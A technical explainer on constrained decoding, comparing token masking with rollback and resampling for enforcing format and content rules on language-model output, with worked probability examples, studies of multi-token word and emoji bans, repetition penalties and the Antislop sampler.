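# Constrained decoding as a safety mechanism: masking tokens before emission versus rolling back and resampling

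## How a model's output can be restricted while it is being written

Constrained decoding enforces a rule on a language model's output while the model is still producing it. The rule may concern format (the answer must be valid JSON, a common notation for structured data) or content (no slurs, personal data or instructions for a weapon). Software can enforce the rule in two ways. Masking removes the forbidden options before the software picks the next piece of text. Rollback and resampling involves checking text after the model generates it, deleting any stretch that breaks the rule and generating that stretch again.

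Developers can also train a model to avoid certain outputs, or tell it to in the prompt, but both methods make violations rarer without ruling them out. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained LLM Generation over a Refinement Order of Grammar Fragments*, explain the difference using the support set, the options that the software can emit at all. Prompting and fine-tuning shift probabilities within that set, while a mask removes options from it. This makes constrained decoding attractive for safety, though it only helps with rules that software can check.

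### From scores to streamed text

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word, or a few bytes of a character, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, often more than a hundred thousand. At every step the model takes in the text so far and computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

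pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The serving software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end or reaches a length limit.

T is the temperature, one of several settings that affect which token is drawn. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes these to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at zero the software always takes the most likely token. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models, also offers top-p and min-p. Top-p keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a chosen level, so a top-p of 0.8 keeps the first two tokens here. Min-p discards every token whose probability is below a chosen fraction of the most likely token's, so a min-p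 of 0.2 sets the cutoff at 0.12 and drops the third. These settings trim unlikely tokens regardless of meaning, so a slur with a probability of 0.6 would pass through all of them.

The KV cache stores intermediate results (the "keys" and "values" of the model's attention layers) for every token already in the text, so the model doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. The entries for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. Streaming means sending text to the user while the model is still generating. vLLM has a setting for how many new tokens to batch into each message. Once the server has sent a message, it can't retract it without the user being able to notice.

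### Masking: removing tokens before the draw

Suppose a rule forbids the most likely of the three tokens in the earlier example. The mask is a list of zeros and ones, with one entry for each token in the vocabulary. According to *Constrained Decoding*, part of the documentation for XGrammar, an open-source library that builds such masks, the software sets the logit of every disallowed token to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a probability of exactly 0. The other two tokens keep their logits, so their probabilities stay in a ratio of three to one. Those probabilities were 0.3 and 0.1, and dividing each by their sum, 0.4, gives new probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25.

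The mask should be applied before top-p or min-p. With top-p at 0.5, the 0.6 token is the only one kept, so masking it afterward would leave nothing to sample. But masking a likely token first can let in tokens that the sampler would otherwise have excluded as too improbable. With min-p at 0.2, the third token starts at 0.1, below the cutoff of 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. Once the 0.6 token is masked and the remaining probabilities are rescaled, the cutoff is 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15, and the third token, now at 0.25, can be sampled.

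A static mask blocks the same tokens at every step, but most formats need a mask that changes with the text. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2026) describes the general loop. At each step, a component called a completion engine checks whether each token in the vocabulary would be a valid continuation of the text so far, and returns a mask that blocks the rest.

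The check is simple for a regular expression, a compact pattern that describes a set of strings. The pattern `[0-9][0-9]:[0-9][0-9]` describes times such as 14:30. Software converts it into a finite-state automaton, a diagram of states joined by arrows, each labelled with a character. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) explains that the arrows leaving the current state determine the valid next tokens. After "14" the only arrow is a colon. The mask therefore allows the token ":" and, if the vocabulary has them, ":3" and ":30", because every character of those tokens follows an arrow. It blocks "3" and ":3x". The engine has to check the whole token, and the same paper criticizes an earlier method for accepting long tokens that began validly but ended invalidly.

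Regular expressions cannot match brackets nested to any depth, so JSON and programming languages need a context-free grammar, a set of rules that can refer to themselves, and a parser that tracks which brackets are still open. In XGrammar, a matcher object takes the token just sampled, updates its state and fills in the next mask. A precise definition of the mask has to use bytes, since a token may hold only part of a character. *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) writes b(v) for the byte sequence of a token v. If x is the text so far and L is the set of strings the grammar allows, the mask allows v exactly when some text w can follow x and b(v) to form a string in L. It allows the end marker only when x is already in L.

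If the engine is exact, every finished output obeys the grammar, but an unfinished one may not. Zhang and colleagues point out that the token budget can run out when the model has written only a valid beginning, such as a JSON object without its closing bracket.

### Rollback: deleting text and trying again

With rollback, the model generates text as usual, and a detector (a string match, a parser or a classifier) checks it after each token or sentence. When the detector reports a violation, the software deletes tokens back to some earlier point along with their entries in the KV cache, changes something about the next attempt, and samples a new continuation. The cache entries for the remaining text stay valid because they don't depend on later tokens.

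Without the change, rollback can waste computation. Suppose the 0.6 token completes a banned string, and the software steps back one token and draws again from the same probabilities. It needs 1/0.4 = 2.5 draws on average to get past the banned token, and the other two tokens end up with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, just as they would under a mask. At temperature zero, it draws the same token forever. Rollback becomes more useful when a violation can be detected only several tokens after the choice that led to it. A simple mask can block only the last token of the violation, and by then the text may have no good continuation. Rollback can return to the earlier choice, and later cases show how much this alters the probabilities of permitted text.

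The builder of such a loop must decide what detects a violation, how far back to go, what to change before resampling and when to give up. In *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024) ran a loop that makes each decision explicit. They asked a small open model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, to write passages of up to 200 tokens without a given vowel.

- **Detection:** a string check for the forbidden letter.
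- **Distance:** a random test, based on how the model's probabilities had changed after the failure, decided how much of the text to keep. It usually kept most of it. An older method in the same comparison, ASAp, went back to the beginning every time.
- **Change:** the software removed the failed sequence from the model's distribution, so that it could not draw that exact sequence again.
- **Giving up:** after 2,000 calls to the model, the loop stopped and returned the last text from before an error.

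Each part of this design can vary. A classifier can replace the string check, and when resampling fails, the system can return a refusal instead of truncated text. In every version, the software must delete words before the user sees them, so a system that streams its output has to hold the most recent tokens in a buffer.

### Can later text undo a violation?

Stopping at the first violation makes sense only if later text could not correct it. Melcer and colleagues formally assume that if a string is in the set of errors, every longer string that begins with it is too, so "adding additional text does not negate an error".

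A model cannot correct some errors by writing more. *AGDecode* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an unfinished C function that requests a block of memory, stores the address in `x`, and immediately writes the result of `16 / num` to that address. If the request failed, `x` points to nothing; if `num` is zero, the division has no defined result. No later line can repair either fault, because the faulty statement runs first. Similarly, apologizing after leaking a telephone number does not make the number private again.

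Melcer and colleagues name two cases where the assumption fails: profane words inside harmless ones and code that does not parse yet. The first three letters of "assessment" match a vulgar word, and a program with an open bracket is invalid until the bracket is closed. To handle these cases, a filter can match strings only after the word has ended, and a parser can test whether the text could still become valid, which is the test a grammar mask already uses.

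The start of a passage on a sensitive subject may not show whether the whole is harmful. A paragraph that sets out a racist claim may go on to rebut it, and a description of a poison may lead to first-aid advice. But a working synthesis route stays usable whatever disclaimer follows it. A detector that waits for more text can judge such cases better, but the user waits longer and the system has more text to delete if the detector rejects it.

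### Rules about strings and rules about meaning

A program can check the rule "the output never contains this word" from the characters alone, because it is a rule about strings. The rule "the output never helps anyone build a weapon" is about meaning, and two texts that share almost no words can both break it.

Many useful rules fall between these two cases because they need outside facts but no judgement. For example, the legal column names in a database query depend on the database. Zhang and colleagues let a model write any identifier in the column position, and all 90 queries generated on their test subset named a column that did not exist. When they rebuilt the grammar during generation from the list of real columns, the mask made such names impossible to write. They also prove that, within their model, a mask can enforce that a name exists, that its type fits and that it is declared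 before it is used, but cannot in general check whether a computed value is correct or whether a program halts.

Maninger and colleagues also found that masks can guarantee legal calls but not correct ones. They derived masks from the specifications of web services, which eliminated illegal addresses and arguments in generated code. On a synthetic benchmark, the average rate of fully correct calls rose by 143% or 209%, depending on how much of the call the model had to write. Some calls can still be wrong because a legal call can request the wrong thing.

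A check can fail by missing a violation or by blocking acceptable text. *ChopChop* (2025), which presents a framework for constraining generated programs, defines two corresponding properties of a monitor, the procedure that decides whether the text so far may stand. A monitor is sound if every partial text it accepts can be extended into a full text that satisfies the rule, and complete if it accepts every partial text that can be extended this way. Neither property is much use alone, since a monitor that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Even a monitor with both properties enforces only the rule as written, so one enforcing the time pattern above would still accept 99:99.

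Software can enforce a regular expression without blocking valid text or allowing invalid text. With harder rules, it has to trade one kind of error against the other. The system of Maghera and colleagues uses a logic solver that sometimes returns no answer. The system can then reject the token, which risks blocking good code, or continue generating and verify the code after it is written. A harm classifier will typically make both kinds of error, and changing its threshold reduces one while increasing the other.

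### What developers can switch on in late 2026

OpenAI's controls centre on format. With *Structured Outputs*, a developer supplies a JSON Schema, which describes the permitted fields and their types, and the output conforms to it unless the model refuses for safety reasons or hits the token limit. The launch announcement, *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, reported perfect conformance for a new model on OpenAI's own tests, against less than 40% for an older one. OpenAI had also trained its models to understand schemas better, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the constraint.

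The same enforcement extends to tool calls, the requests that a model writes for other software to execute. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes a strict mode that makes the arguments follow a schema, and a setting that limits the model to a subset of its tools. Strict mode turns off when a fine-tuned model makes several calls in one turn, which matters to anyone relying on it for safety.

Open serving software gives finer control. vLLM's *Structured Outputs* accepts a list of fixed choices, a regular expression, a JSON Schema or a context-free grammar, which libraries such as XGrammar enforce. It also accepts structural tags, which constrain only marked regions of otherwise free text. XGrammar's *Structural Tag Usage* adds formats that work on individual tokens, including one that excludes them. For Qwen3 Coder models, the constraints might lapse during reasoning unless the operator explicitly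 enables them there, according to vLLM's documentation.

vLLM's sampling parameters include a list of allowed tokens, adjustable biases on individual logits, a list of bad words, and strings that end generation when they appear. The treatment of bad words made of several tokens needs its own section. Another parameter detects repetitive text and ends the response when a pattern recurs too often. None of these parameters deletes the offending tokens and resamples, so an operator who wants rollback has to write that loop.

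## Banning a word or emoji that spans several tokens

A list of bad words contains strings, but a mask works on tokens. A mask can ban a string cleanly only if the string is exactly one token, and many strings aren't. For example, a vocabulary might split "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic". Masking "cat" at every step also blocks the word "cat" and any other word the model begins with that token, while masking "atonic" blocks a medical term for muscles without tone. A static mask can't ban "atonic" only when it follows "cat".

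### Why emoji are hard to ban

UTF-8, the usual text encoding, uses one byte for an unaccented Latin letter and up to four for other characters. Most emoji take four. In hexadecimal, the pistol emoji is F0 9F 94 AB, the microscope is F0 9F 94 AC and the telescope is F0 9F 94 AD. The bytes F0 9F 94 can begin 64 characters, and F0 9F can begin 4,096, including nearly every four-byte emoji.

Many tokenizers start with the 256 possible bytes and add tokens for sequences that are common in a large sample of text. A popular emoji may get its own token, but the model has to write a rarer one as several tokens. Suppose the tokenizer splits the pistol emoji (F0 9F 94 AB) into one token for F0 9F 94 and another for AB. A static mask on the first token stops the model from using it to write any of the 64 characters that start with those three bytes. A static mask on AB also affects other characters,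 since that byte ends "ë" (C3 AB) and many rarer characters that the model may have to write byte by byte.

A mask that changes with the text can block AB only after F0 9F 94. By then the model has written three of the character's four bytes, and only a byte between 80 and BF can complete it. The model can't go back and write a word instead, so it has to finish one of the other 63 symbols that start with the same three bytes.

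A skin tone adds four bytes after the thumbs-up emoji, so a filter that searches for the plain thumbs-up will also catch every version with a skin tone. A family of three takes 18 bytes because it consists of three separate people and two invisible joining characters.

### One word, many token sequences

A model can write a word in pieces even when its vocabulary has a token for the whole word. Clay (2024), in *Using Finite State Machine (FSM) and Rollback Mechanism*, a blog post with code, lists the 16 token sequences that spell "talk" in the vocabulary of Gemma 2, an open model from Google. Four letters can be divided in eight ways, Gemma 2 has tokens for all the pieces, and each sequence can start with or without a space. A word of n letters has 2ⁿ⁻¹ divisions, so "listen" has 32, or 64 counting the versions with a leading space.

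Models rarely spell a common word with several tokens, because their training text nearly always presents it as one. Masking that token makes the other spellings more likely, since its probability passes to the remaining tokens, including the first pieces of the same word. In an example from Latitude's *Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias*, GPT-3 was asked for the capital of France and gave the token " Paris" a probability of 41%. When Latitude lowered that token's logit by 10, the model answered " paris" in lower case, which it spells with the tokens " par" and "is". When Latitude also suppressed " par", the model answered "France is a country".

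Banning a word can fail because the word with a leading space is a separate token. In the forum thread *How do I use logit bias to ban phrases*, a developer had blocked both tokens that spell "assume", without success. The reply recommended blocking " assume" with its space, the form that normally appears in the middle of a sentence. Token numbers also differ between models. According to the forum post *Feedback on OpenAI API Documentation*, an OpenAI help page listed "time" and " time" as 2435 and 640, their numbers in the old GPT-3 tokenizer, while newer models used 1712 and 892. Banning the old numbers on a newer model would block two unrelated tokens and leave "time" unblocked.

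Searching the decoded text for the banned string avoids most of this, because all 16 token sequences that spell "talk" decode to the same text. Matching on tokens is easier to get wrong. Clay's detector follows a table of banned token sequences and returns to the start when a token doesn't fit, but the posted code never checks whether that token itself begins a banned word. If the model writes " list" followed by " talk", the detector treats " list" as a possible start of " listen", resets when " talk" arrives, and misses the banned word.

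With either approach, the person writing the rule has to choose whether to ban an exact string, a whole word or a stem (the part that related forms share). Clay's table includes only sequences that spell the exact word, so "talks" and "talking" pass if the model writes them as single tokens. Searching the text for the letters "talk" would catch both, but also "stalk".

### Tokens that cross a boundary

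A token can also contain the end of one element and the beginning of the next. A ban on semicolons, for instance, has to cover the token `);` as well as `;`. For the same reason, a grammar mask can block text that the grammar allows.

Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev (2024) studied this problem in JSON in *Guiding LLMs The Right Way*. Without a constraint, their example model wrote a token that combined white space with a quotation mark. A naive mask blocked this token, even though it was legal JSON, because the mask allowed only tokens that fitted inside one grammar element, such as white space alone or a quotation mark alone. The model instead inserted a tab and continued with spacing that it would not normally have used. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call these combined tokens "bridge tokens", and they define a method as minimally invasive if the constrained model can still produce every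 valid output that the unconstrained model could.

Their own method, Domino, can look ahead across several grammar elements when it decides whether to allow a token. They tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with the answers in JSON:

| Lookahead | Mistral 7B | Llama-2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 41.5% | 15.5% |
| None | 30.8% | 0.0% |
| One element | 10.0% | 3.6% |
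| Unlimited | 41.8% | 15.7% |

The mask enforces the grammar even without lookahead, so the lost accuracy came from blocking legal tokens. Without bridge tokens such as `},`, Llama-2 could not write a list of more than one object. Mistral did worse with one element of lookahead than with none, so a little lookahead was not a safe compromise.

*Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) uses a toy grammar to show why these checks are hard. The grammar alternates between two elements, an "a" followed by one or more "b"s and an "a" followed by one or more "c"s. At the start of the text, the token "aba" is legal because "ab" completes one element and the last "a" opens the next. The next letter must be "c", although "b" was also legal after the first "a". The software has to make this check for every token in the vocabulary in every parser state.

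Park and colleagues found that earlier methods could take more than a second per token during generation or more than 30 minutes to prepare each grammar. Their tool took 5 to 32 milliseconds per token and prepared grammars 17.71 times faster on average than comparable methods. They also found bugs in existing tools, including some that masked valid tokens.

### How common settings treat longer entries

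OpenAI's `logit_bias` parameter takes token numbers and a bias for each, from -100 to 100. According to OpenAI's *Class CompletionCreateParams.LogitBias*, a reference page for its Java library, the software adds the bias to the model's logits before sampling. A bias of -100 multiplies a token's weight by e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which effectively bans the token. A bias of -1 multiplies the weight by 0.37, which in the France example reduced " Paris" from 41% to 20%, still slightly ahead of " par" at 18%.

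The parameter can't target a token only when it follows another, so to ban a word that spans several tokens, a developer has to suppress at least one of those tokens wherever it occurs. Every example on OpenAI's help page is a word with its own token.

Latitude accepted this side effect when it let players ban words from their stories. The software found every single-token form of the word and gave it a bias of -100. "Suddenly" had three such forms, which differed in capitalization and leading space. When a word needed several tokens, the software also made its first token less likely. Latitude acknowledged that this could suppress acceptable but rare words and said it was still working on the trade-off.

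In Hugging Face's Transformers library, by contrast, sequence bias applies only to the last token of an entry, at the step where that token would complete the sequence, according to *Utilities for Generation*. The library's bad-words processor uses the same code to ban sequences. A ban on "cat" followed by "atonic" has no effect until the model has written "cat", when it blocks "atonic" for one step. Both tokens remain available elsewhere. vLLM's list of bad words follows the same rule.

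This avoids the losses of a static mask, but the software still intervenes only after the model has generated the opening token. Hugging Face suggests two remedies for sequence biases. One is beam search, which develops several candidate texts at once and can drop one that runs into a penalized sequence. The other is to bias the earlier tokens as well, though this again suppresses some other words that contain them.

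### Four ways to ban one emoji

An invented example shows how much the choice of ban matters. Suppose the model is about to write either an emoji or ordinary text. The opening token of the emoji has a probability of 0.5, and ordinary text has the other 0.5. After the opening token, the banned emoji has a probability of 0.9, and its permitted siblings (other emoji with the same opening token) share the remaining 0.1. Without a ban, the model writes:

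- the banned emoji with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45
- a sibling with probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05
- ordinary text with probability 0.5

The natural standard for comparison is the target distribution, in which the banned emoji has probability 0 and the other probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. Those probabilities sum to 0.55 before rescaling, so siblings should appear with probability 0.05 / 0.55 ≈ 0.091 and ordinary text with probability 0.5 / 0.55 ≈ 0.909.

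**Always banning the opening token** reduces the probability of the banned emoji, and of every other emoji that starts with that token, to 0, and the model always writes ordinary text instead.

**Masking only the final token** leaves the opening token's probability at 0.5. Once the model has written that token, it can only continue to a sibling (another symbol that starts the same way), so the siblings' combined probability at that point rises from 0.1 to 1. Siblings then appear with probability 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, ten times as often as before the ban. If the banned emoji is a pistol, half of all outputs contain a microscope, a telescope or another symbol that the model would rarely have chosen.

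**Rolling back and then banning the opening token at that position** leaves the first attempt unrestricted. That attempt produces ordinary text with probability 0.5 or a sibling with probability 0.05, and the software keeps either result. If the attempt produces the banned emoji, which has probability 0.45, the software deletes both tokens, blocks the opening token at that position only, and samples again. The second attempt can produce only ordinary text, so siblings keep their probability of 0.05 and ordinary text rises to 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95.

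| Method | Siblings | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Target distribution | 0.091 | 0.909 |
| Opening token always banned | 0 | 1 |
| Final token masked | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rollback, then opening token banned at that position | 0.05 | 0.95 |

All three bans remove the pistol, but they change the other probabilities by different amounts. The probability of siblings is 0.409 too high when the software masks the final token and 0.041 too low under rollback. The first error is ten times the second, just as ordinary text (0.5) was ten times as likely as siblings (0.05) before any ban. The two ratios match for other numbers too. If p is the probability of the opening token and b is the share of the banned emoji after it, the errors are pb(1 - p) / (1 - pb) and p²b(1 - b) / (1 - pb). Their ratio is (1 - p) / (p(1 - b)), which is the probability of ordinary text divided by that of siblings. Rollback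 therefore comes closer to the target whenever the model was more likely to write ordinary text than a sibling.

Rollback wastes computation, because the software deletes two tokens after 45% of first attempts in this example. After deleting them, the software could instead draw again without any ban, which would reproduce the target distribution here and take an average of 1 / 0.55 ≈ 1.8 attempts. But, like any plain retry, this fails at temperature zero.

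With a real vocabulary, the software may need to roll back more than once at the same position. If it blocks " talk" in Gemma 2, the model could still spell the word starting with " tal", " ta" or " t". Clay keeps a list of blocked tokens for each position, so the software can add each of these as the model tries it. Blocking a token also blocks any harmless word that the model would have started with that token, but only at that position.

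### A test with the game of Taboo

In the party game Taboo, a player describes a word without using the forbidden words listed on a card, and other players try to guess it. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, used the game to compare a static mask with word-level rollback. They transcribed 194 cards from an Italian edition and asked two open models, running at temperature zero, for descriptions of up to 30 words. They tested Google's Gemma-3-4b and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the latter with and without written reasoning before the answer. The rule banned the forbidden words and any word with the same root.

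To build the static mask, the software extracted the stems of the forbidden words, then blocked every token that was the beginning of a stem or started with one. This catches inflected forms and words split across several tokens, but it also blocks many unrelated words. One card for the exclamation *accipicchia* forbade the phrase *per la miseria*. Because *per* ("for") and *la* ("the") became forbidden stems, the mask blocked 2,171 tokens, including common prepositions and articles and the unrelated word *larghezza* ("width"). Across all the cards, the mask blocked an average of 469 tokens out of 262,145, or 0.18% of the vocabulary. This percentage understates the damage when the blocked tokens include some of the most common words in Italian.

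The rollback method checked the stem of each word after the word was complete. If the stem matched a forbidden one, the software deleted the word. It then blocked the word's first token at that position and resumed, as in the emoji example. Because the software blocked no tokens in advance, *per* and *la* stayed available on the *accipicchia* card.

| Share of descriptions that followed the rules | Gemma-3-4b | gpt-oss-20b with reasoning | gpt-oss-20b without reasoning |
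|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of forbidden words | 34.0% | 34.0% | 24.7% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 91.2% | 97.4% | 72.2% |
| Static mask | 98.5% | 92.3% | 82.5% |
| Word-level rollback | 96.4% | 87.1% | 82.0% |

Most of the remaining failures did not involve forbidden words, which weakens the static mask's apparent lead over the other ban and, for the reasoning model, the apparent lead of a simple instruction over both bans. The scoring also counted a description as a failure if it contained the target word, which gives away the answer, but neither the prompt nor the bans ruled that word out. For Gemma, every failure under either ban was of this kind. The difference between 98.5% and 96.4% is four cards.

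Leaks were more common with gpt-oss. With reasoning, it revealed the target word in 2.1% of descriptions when given the instruction, 7.7% under the static mask and 12.4% under rollback. Without reasoning, the figure was 17.5% under both bans. This is probably because banning the obvious descriptive words left the target word as one of the most likely remaining options. The static mask may have prevented some leaks by accident, since it blocked short tokens that the target word could also have needed.

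Both methods blocked the forbidden words almost perfectly. The static mask let none through. Rollback let none through for Gemma, one for gpt-oss without reasoning, and about three for gpt-oss with reasoning. Prompting allowed violations in all three setups, even though it gave the reasoning model its best overall score. An operator who needs to exclude a fixed list of words would therefore learn little from the overall scores. Adding the target word to the list would have blocked most of the failures.

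Candussio and colleagues also tested how useful the descriptions were by giving each one to a judge model and checking whether the first token of the target word was among the judge's ten most likely next tokens. Under this measure, another word with the same first token would also count as a correct guess. With Gemma as both writer and judge, the success rate was 11.3% for prompted descriptions, 17.5% under the static mask and 17.0% under rollback. Leaks can't explain the gain from the static mask, because the leak rate was 1.5% for both prompted and masked descriptions. For gpt-oss without reasoning, the success rate with the same judge rose from 18.6% to more than 24% under both bans, but the leak rate also rose by 14 percentage points, so the gain is weak evidence that the descriptions improved.

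Candussio and colleagues suggest that a model under a ban finds less obvious but more precise paraphrases, while a model that has only been told to avoid certain words becomes vague. Human guesses were consistent with this. People identified the target from 38.1% of the descriptions written under a ban (24 of 63) and 23.4% of the prompted ones (15 of 64), though the difference could still be chance. Both rates are far below those for descriptions written by people, from which other people guessed the word 85% of the time when the writer had prepared and 95% when the description was spontaneous.

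Some descriptions avoided the banned words but got the meaning wrong. Under a ban, Gemma described *semolino* ("semolina") as a small, often salty drop of liquid, like a tear. The models also switched out of Italian in 6.35% of the descriptions written under a ban, while prompted descriptions always stayed in Italian. The banned stems were Italian, so an English or French word with the same meaning could pass both the mask and the rollback check.

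## Banning thousands of phrases: the Antislop sampler and the limits of penalties

Each card in the Taboo test forbade only a few words. With a list of thousands, a static mask blocks more harmless words, and rollback interrupts the model more often. The general controls that most serving software offers against repetitive text can't replace such a list, because they change token probabilities without any record of which content is forbidden.

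### Penalties on tokens that have already appeared

Three common penalties lower the score of any token that is already in the text. If z is the token's logit and n is the number of times it has appeared, the new logit is:

| Penalty | New logit |
|---|---|
| Presence | z − β |
| Frequency | z − αn |
| Repetition | z / ρ if z is positive, z × ρ if z is negative |

The operator chooses β, α and ρ, with ρ greater than 1. A presence penalty of 1 has the same effect as a logit bias of −1. In the earlier three-token example, it would lower the most likely token's probability from 0.6 to about 0.36 if only that token was already in the text. But the penalty is zero until a token first appears, so if that token is a slur, the model can write it once at full probability and will still write it about a third of the time when the same choice comes up again.

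In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) point out another flaw in the repetition penalty. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the original probabilities unchanged but changes the penalty's strength. With ρ at 1.2, the penalty reduces a logit of 6 to 5, which multiplies the token's weight by 0.37. If every logit were 6 higher, the penalty would reduce this one from 12 to 10 and multiply the weight by 0.14.

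A fixed penalty can also be too weak to stop a model from repeating itself. Chen and Wang studied models that repeat a passage until they hit the length limit. With top-p at 0.9, a model can't leave such a loop once every token in it has a probability of at least 0.9, because top-p discards all the alternatives. If the other tokens carry no penalty, a penalty of 1, 2 or 3 on the looping token only raises this threshold to 0.961, 0.985 or 0.9945. A frequency penalty grows with each repetition, so it can eventually break the loop. But llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally, counts only the last 64 tokens by default, which limits how large the penalty can get.

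Stronger repetition penalties damage text that is supposed to repeat. A bulleted list needs the same line break and bullet each time, and a script needs the same speakers' names. In a human evaluation in *Don't Repeat Yourself* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026), annotators often remarked that the repetition penalty had broken lists or produced the wrong names.

### DRY and XTC

DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", penalizes repeated sequences instead of repeated tokens. At each step, it looks for an earlier passage that matches the end of the current text and penalizes the token that followed that passage. If the match is n tokens long and n is at least an allowed length L, DRY subtracts λb^(n−L) from that token's logit. In llama.cpp the defaults are 0.8 for λ, 1.75 for b and 2 for L.

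Suppose a story contains "the cat sat on the mat" and the model has just written "the cat sat on the" again. If each word is one token, the match is five tokens long. The penalty on "mat" is 0.8 × 1.75³ ≈ 4.3, which makes its weight about 73 times smaller. After a match of ten tokens, the penalty would be about 70, which would effectively ban the next token. Line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks end a match and never receive a penalty, so the model can still format a list.

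Weidmann and colleagues compared these methods on three models with up to 7 billion parameters. They measured how often the model chose a token that extended a repeat of at least four tokens:

| Method | Steps that extended a repeat |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 12.4% |
| Presence penalty | 11.2% |
| Frequency penalty | 9.7% |
| Repetition penalty | 8.3% |
| DRY | 6.5% |
| Ban on repeating any sequence of a set length | 4.3% |

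The outright ban reduced repetition most, but on Llama-3-70B it also lowered accuracy by more than ten percentage points on two standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, where correct answers often reuse earlier wording. DRY left those scores almost unchanged. On smaller models, however, Chen and Wang found that DRY reduced accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 points. They also found that the exemption for punctuation weakens the penalty in structured text such as JSON. A match there soon reaches a colon or quotation mark, so the penalty stays small however often the model repeats a record.

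XTC, short for "Exclude Top Choices", acts on likely tokens whether or not they have appeared before. Weidmann, Roush and colleagues designed it to make creative writing less predictable (*XTC*, 2026). XTC finds every token whose probability is at least a set threshold. If there are two or more, then with a probability the operator chooses, it removes all of them except the least likely.

With a threshold of 0.2, the three-token example has two eligible tokens, at 0.6 and 0.3. When XTC acts, it removes the first, and the remaining probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25. A mask on the 0.6 token would give the same result, but XTC removed that token only because it was the most likely. If the slur had been the token at 0.3, XTC would have raised its probability to 0.75. If the slur had a probability of 0.95, XTC would have kept it, since no other token could reach the threshold.

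Even if an operator sets all of these controls to their maximum, a model can still write a forbidden phrase the first time it could occur.

### How the Antislop sampler works

In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) describe the Antislop sampler, which uses rollback to enforce a list of forbidden patterns. "Slop" is their term for wording that language models overuse. To find it, they generated 2,000 pieces of creative writing with each model and divided the frequency of each word or phrase by its frequency in human text. Gemma-3-12b, an open model from Google, used the name "Elara" 85,513 times as often as people did. It used "heart hammered ribs", a phrase with its common words removed, 1,192 times as often.

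DRY can't detect this kind of repetition, because "Elara" may be new to each story even if the model uses the name in hundreds of them. The Antislop sampler instead follows these steps:

1. As the model writes, the software stores each token and the probabilities from which it was drawn.
2. After each token, the software checks the text for banned words, phrases and regular expressions.
3. When it finds a match, it deletes the text back to the first token of the match.
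4. It multiplies that token's original probability by 10^(−10s), where s is a setting between 0 and 1 called the ban strength.
5. It applies min-p to the adjusted probabilities and draws again.
6. If it draws the same token, it lets the phrase stand and ignores that violation in later checks, which prevents an endless loop.

An s of 0.1 divides the token's probability by 10, and an s of 0.4 divides it by 10,000. Paech and colleagues call any setting below 1 a soft ban and treat a setting of 1, which divides the probability by ten billion, as a hard ban.

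Regular expressions let the software ban sentence structures as well as fixed wording. Paech and colleagues used them against constructions such as "It's not X, it's Y", where many words can separate the two halves. "Not" is harmless by itself, and only the second half completes the pattern. A mask would have to block either "not" or the second half, but rollback can return to the start and produce a different sentence. In a test with the small open model Qwen3-4b, the method reduced the rate of such constructions to zero.

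As in the emoji example, the adjustment also affects permitted text at that one position. When the software removes "voice barely above a whisper", it also makes "voice cracked" less likely there.

### Why a soft ban can leave a word certain

Paech and colleagues give an example in which a soft ban has no effect. A user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and "tapestry" is on the ban list. The model starts with "The art of Tapestry", which triggers a rollback. "Tapestry" has a probability of 0.99 at that position, and the next most likely token, "Mural", has a probability of 0.0005. The ban strength is 0.2 and min-p is 0.1.

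The software multiplies the probability of "Tapestry", 0.99, by 10⁻², which gives 0.0099. That is still about 20 times the probability of "Mural". With min-p at 0.1, a token must be at least a tenth as likely as the top candidate, so the software discards "Mural". "Tapestry" is the only option left, and its probability after rescaling is 1.

A higher ban strength changes the result in two stages. "Mural" becomes available once 0.0005 is at least a tenth of the reduced probability of "Tapestry":

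0.0005 ≥ 0.1 × 0.99 × 10^(−10s), which gives s ≥ 0.23

"Tapestry" drops out once its own reduced probability is less than a tenth of 0.0005:

0.99 × 10^(−10s) < 0.1 × 0.0005, which gives s > 0.43

Between these values, the model can write either word. If the two were the only candidates, the probabilities would be:

| Ban strength | Reduced probability of "Tapestry" before rescaling | Final probability of "Tapestry" |
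|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0099 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.00099 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 0.000099 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.0000099 | 0 |

Other candidates would lower the two middle values, but they wouldn't change the points at which "Mural" enters and "Tapestry" leaves.

The same calculation works for any banned token. Let R be its original probability divided by that of the best alternative, and let m be the min-p setting. The banned token is the only candidate left when R > 10^(10s) / m, and it is removed when R < m × 10^(10s). The first condition agrees with a general result that Chen and Wang prove for any penalty followed by min-p. With s at 0.4 and m at 0.1, the ban removes a token if it was originally less than 1,000 times as likely as the best alternative, and has no effect if it was more than 100,000 times as likely.

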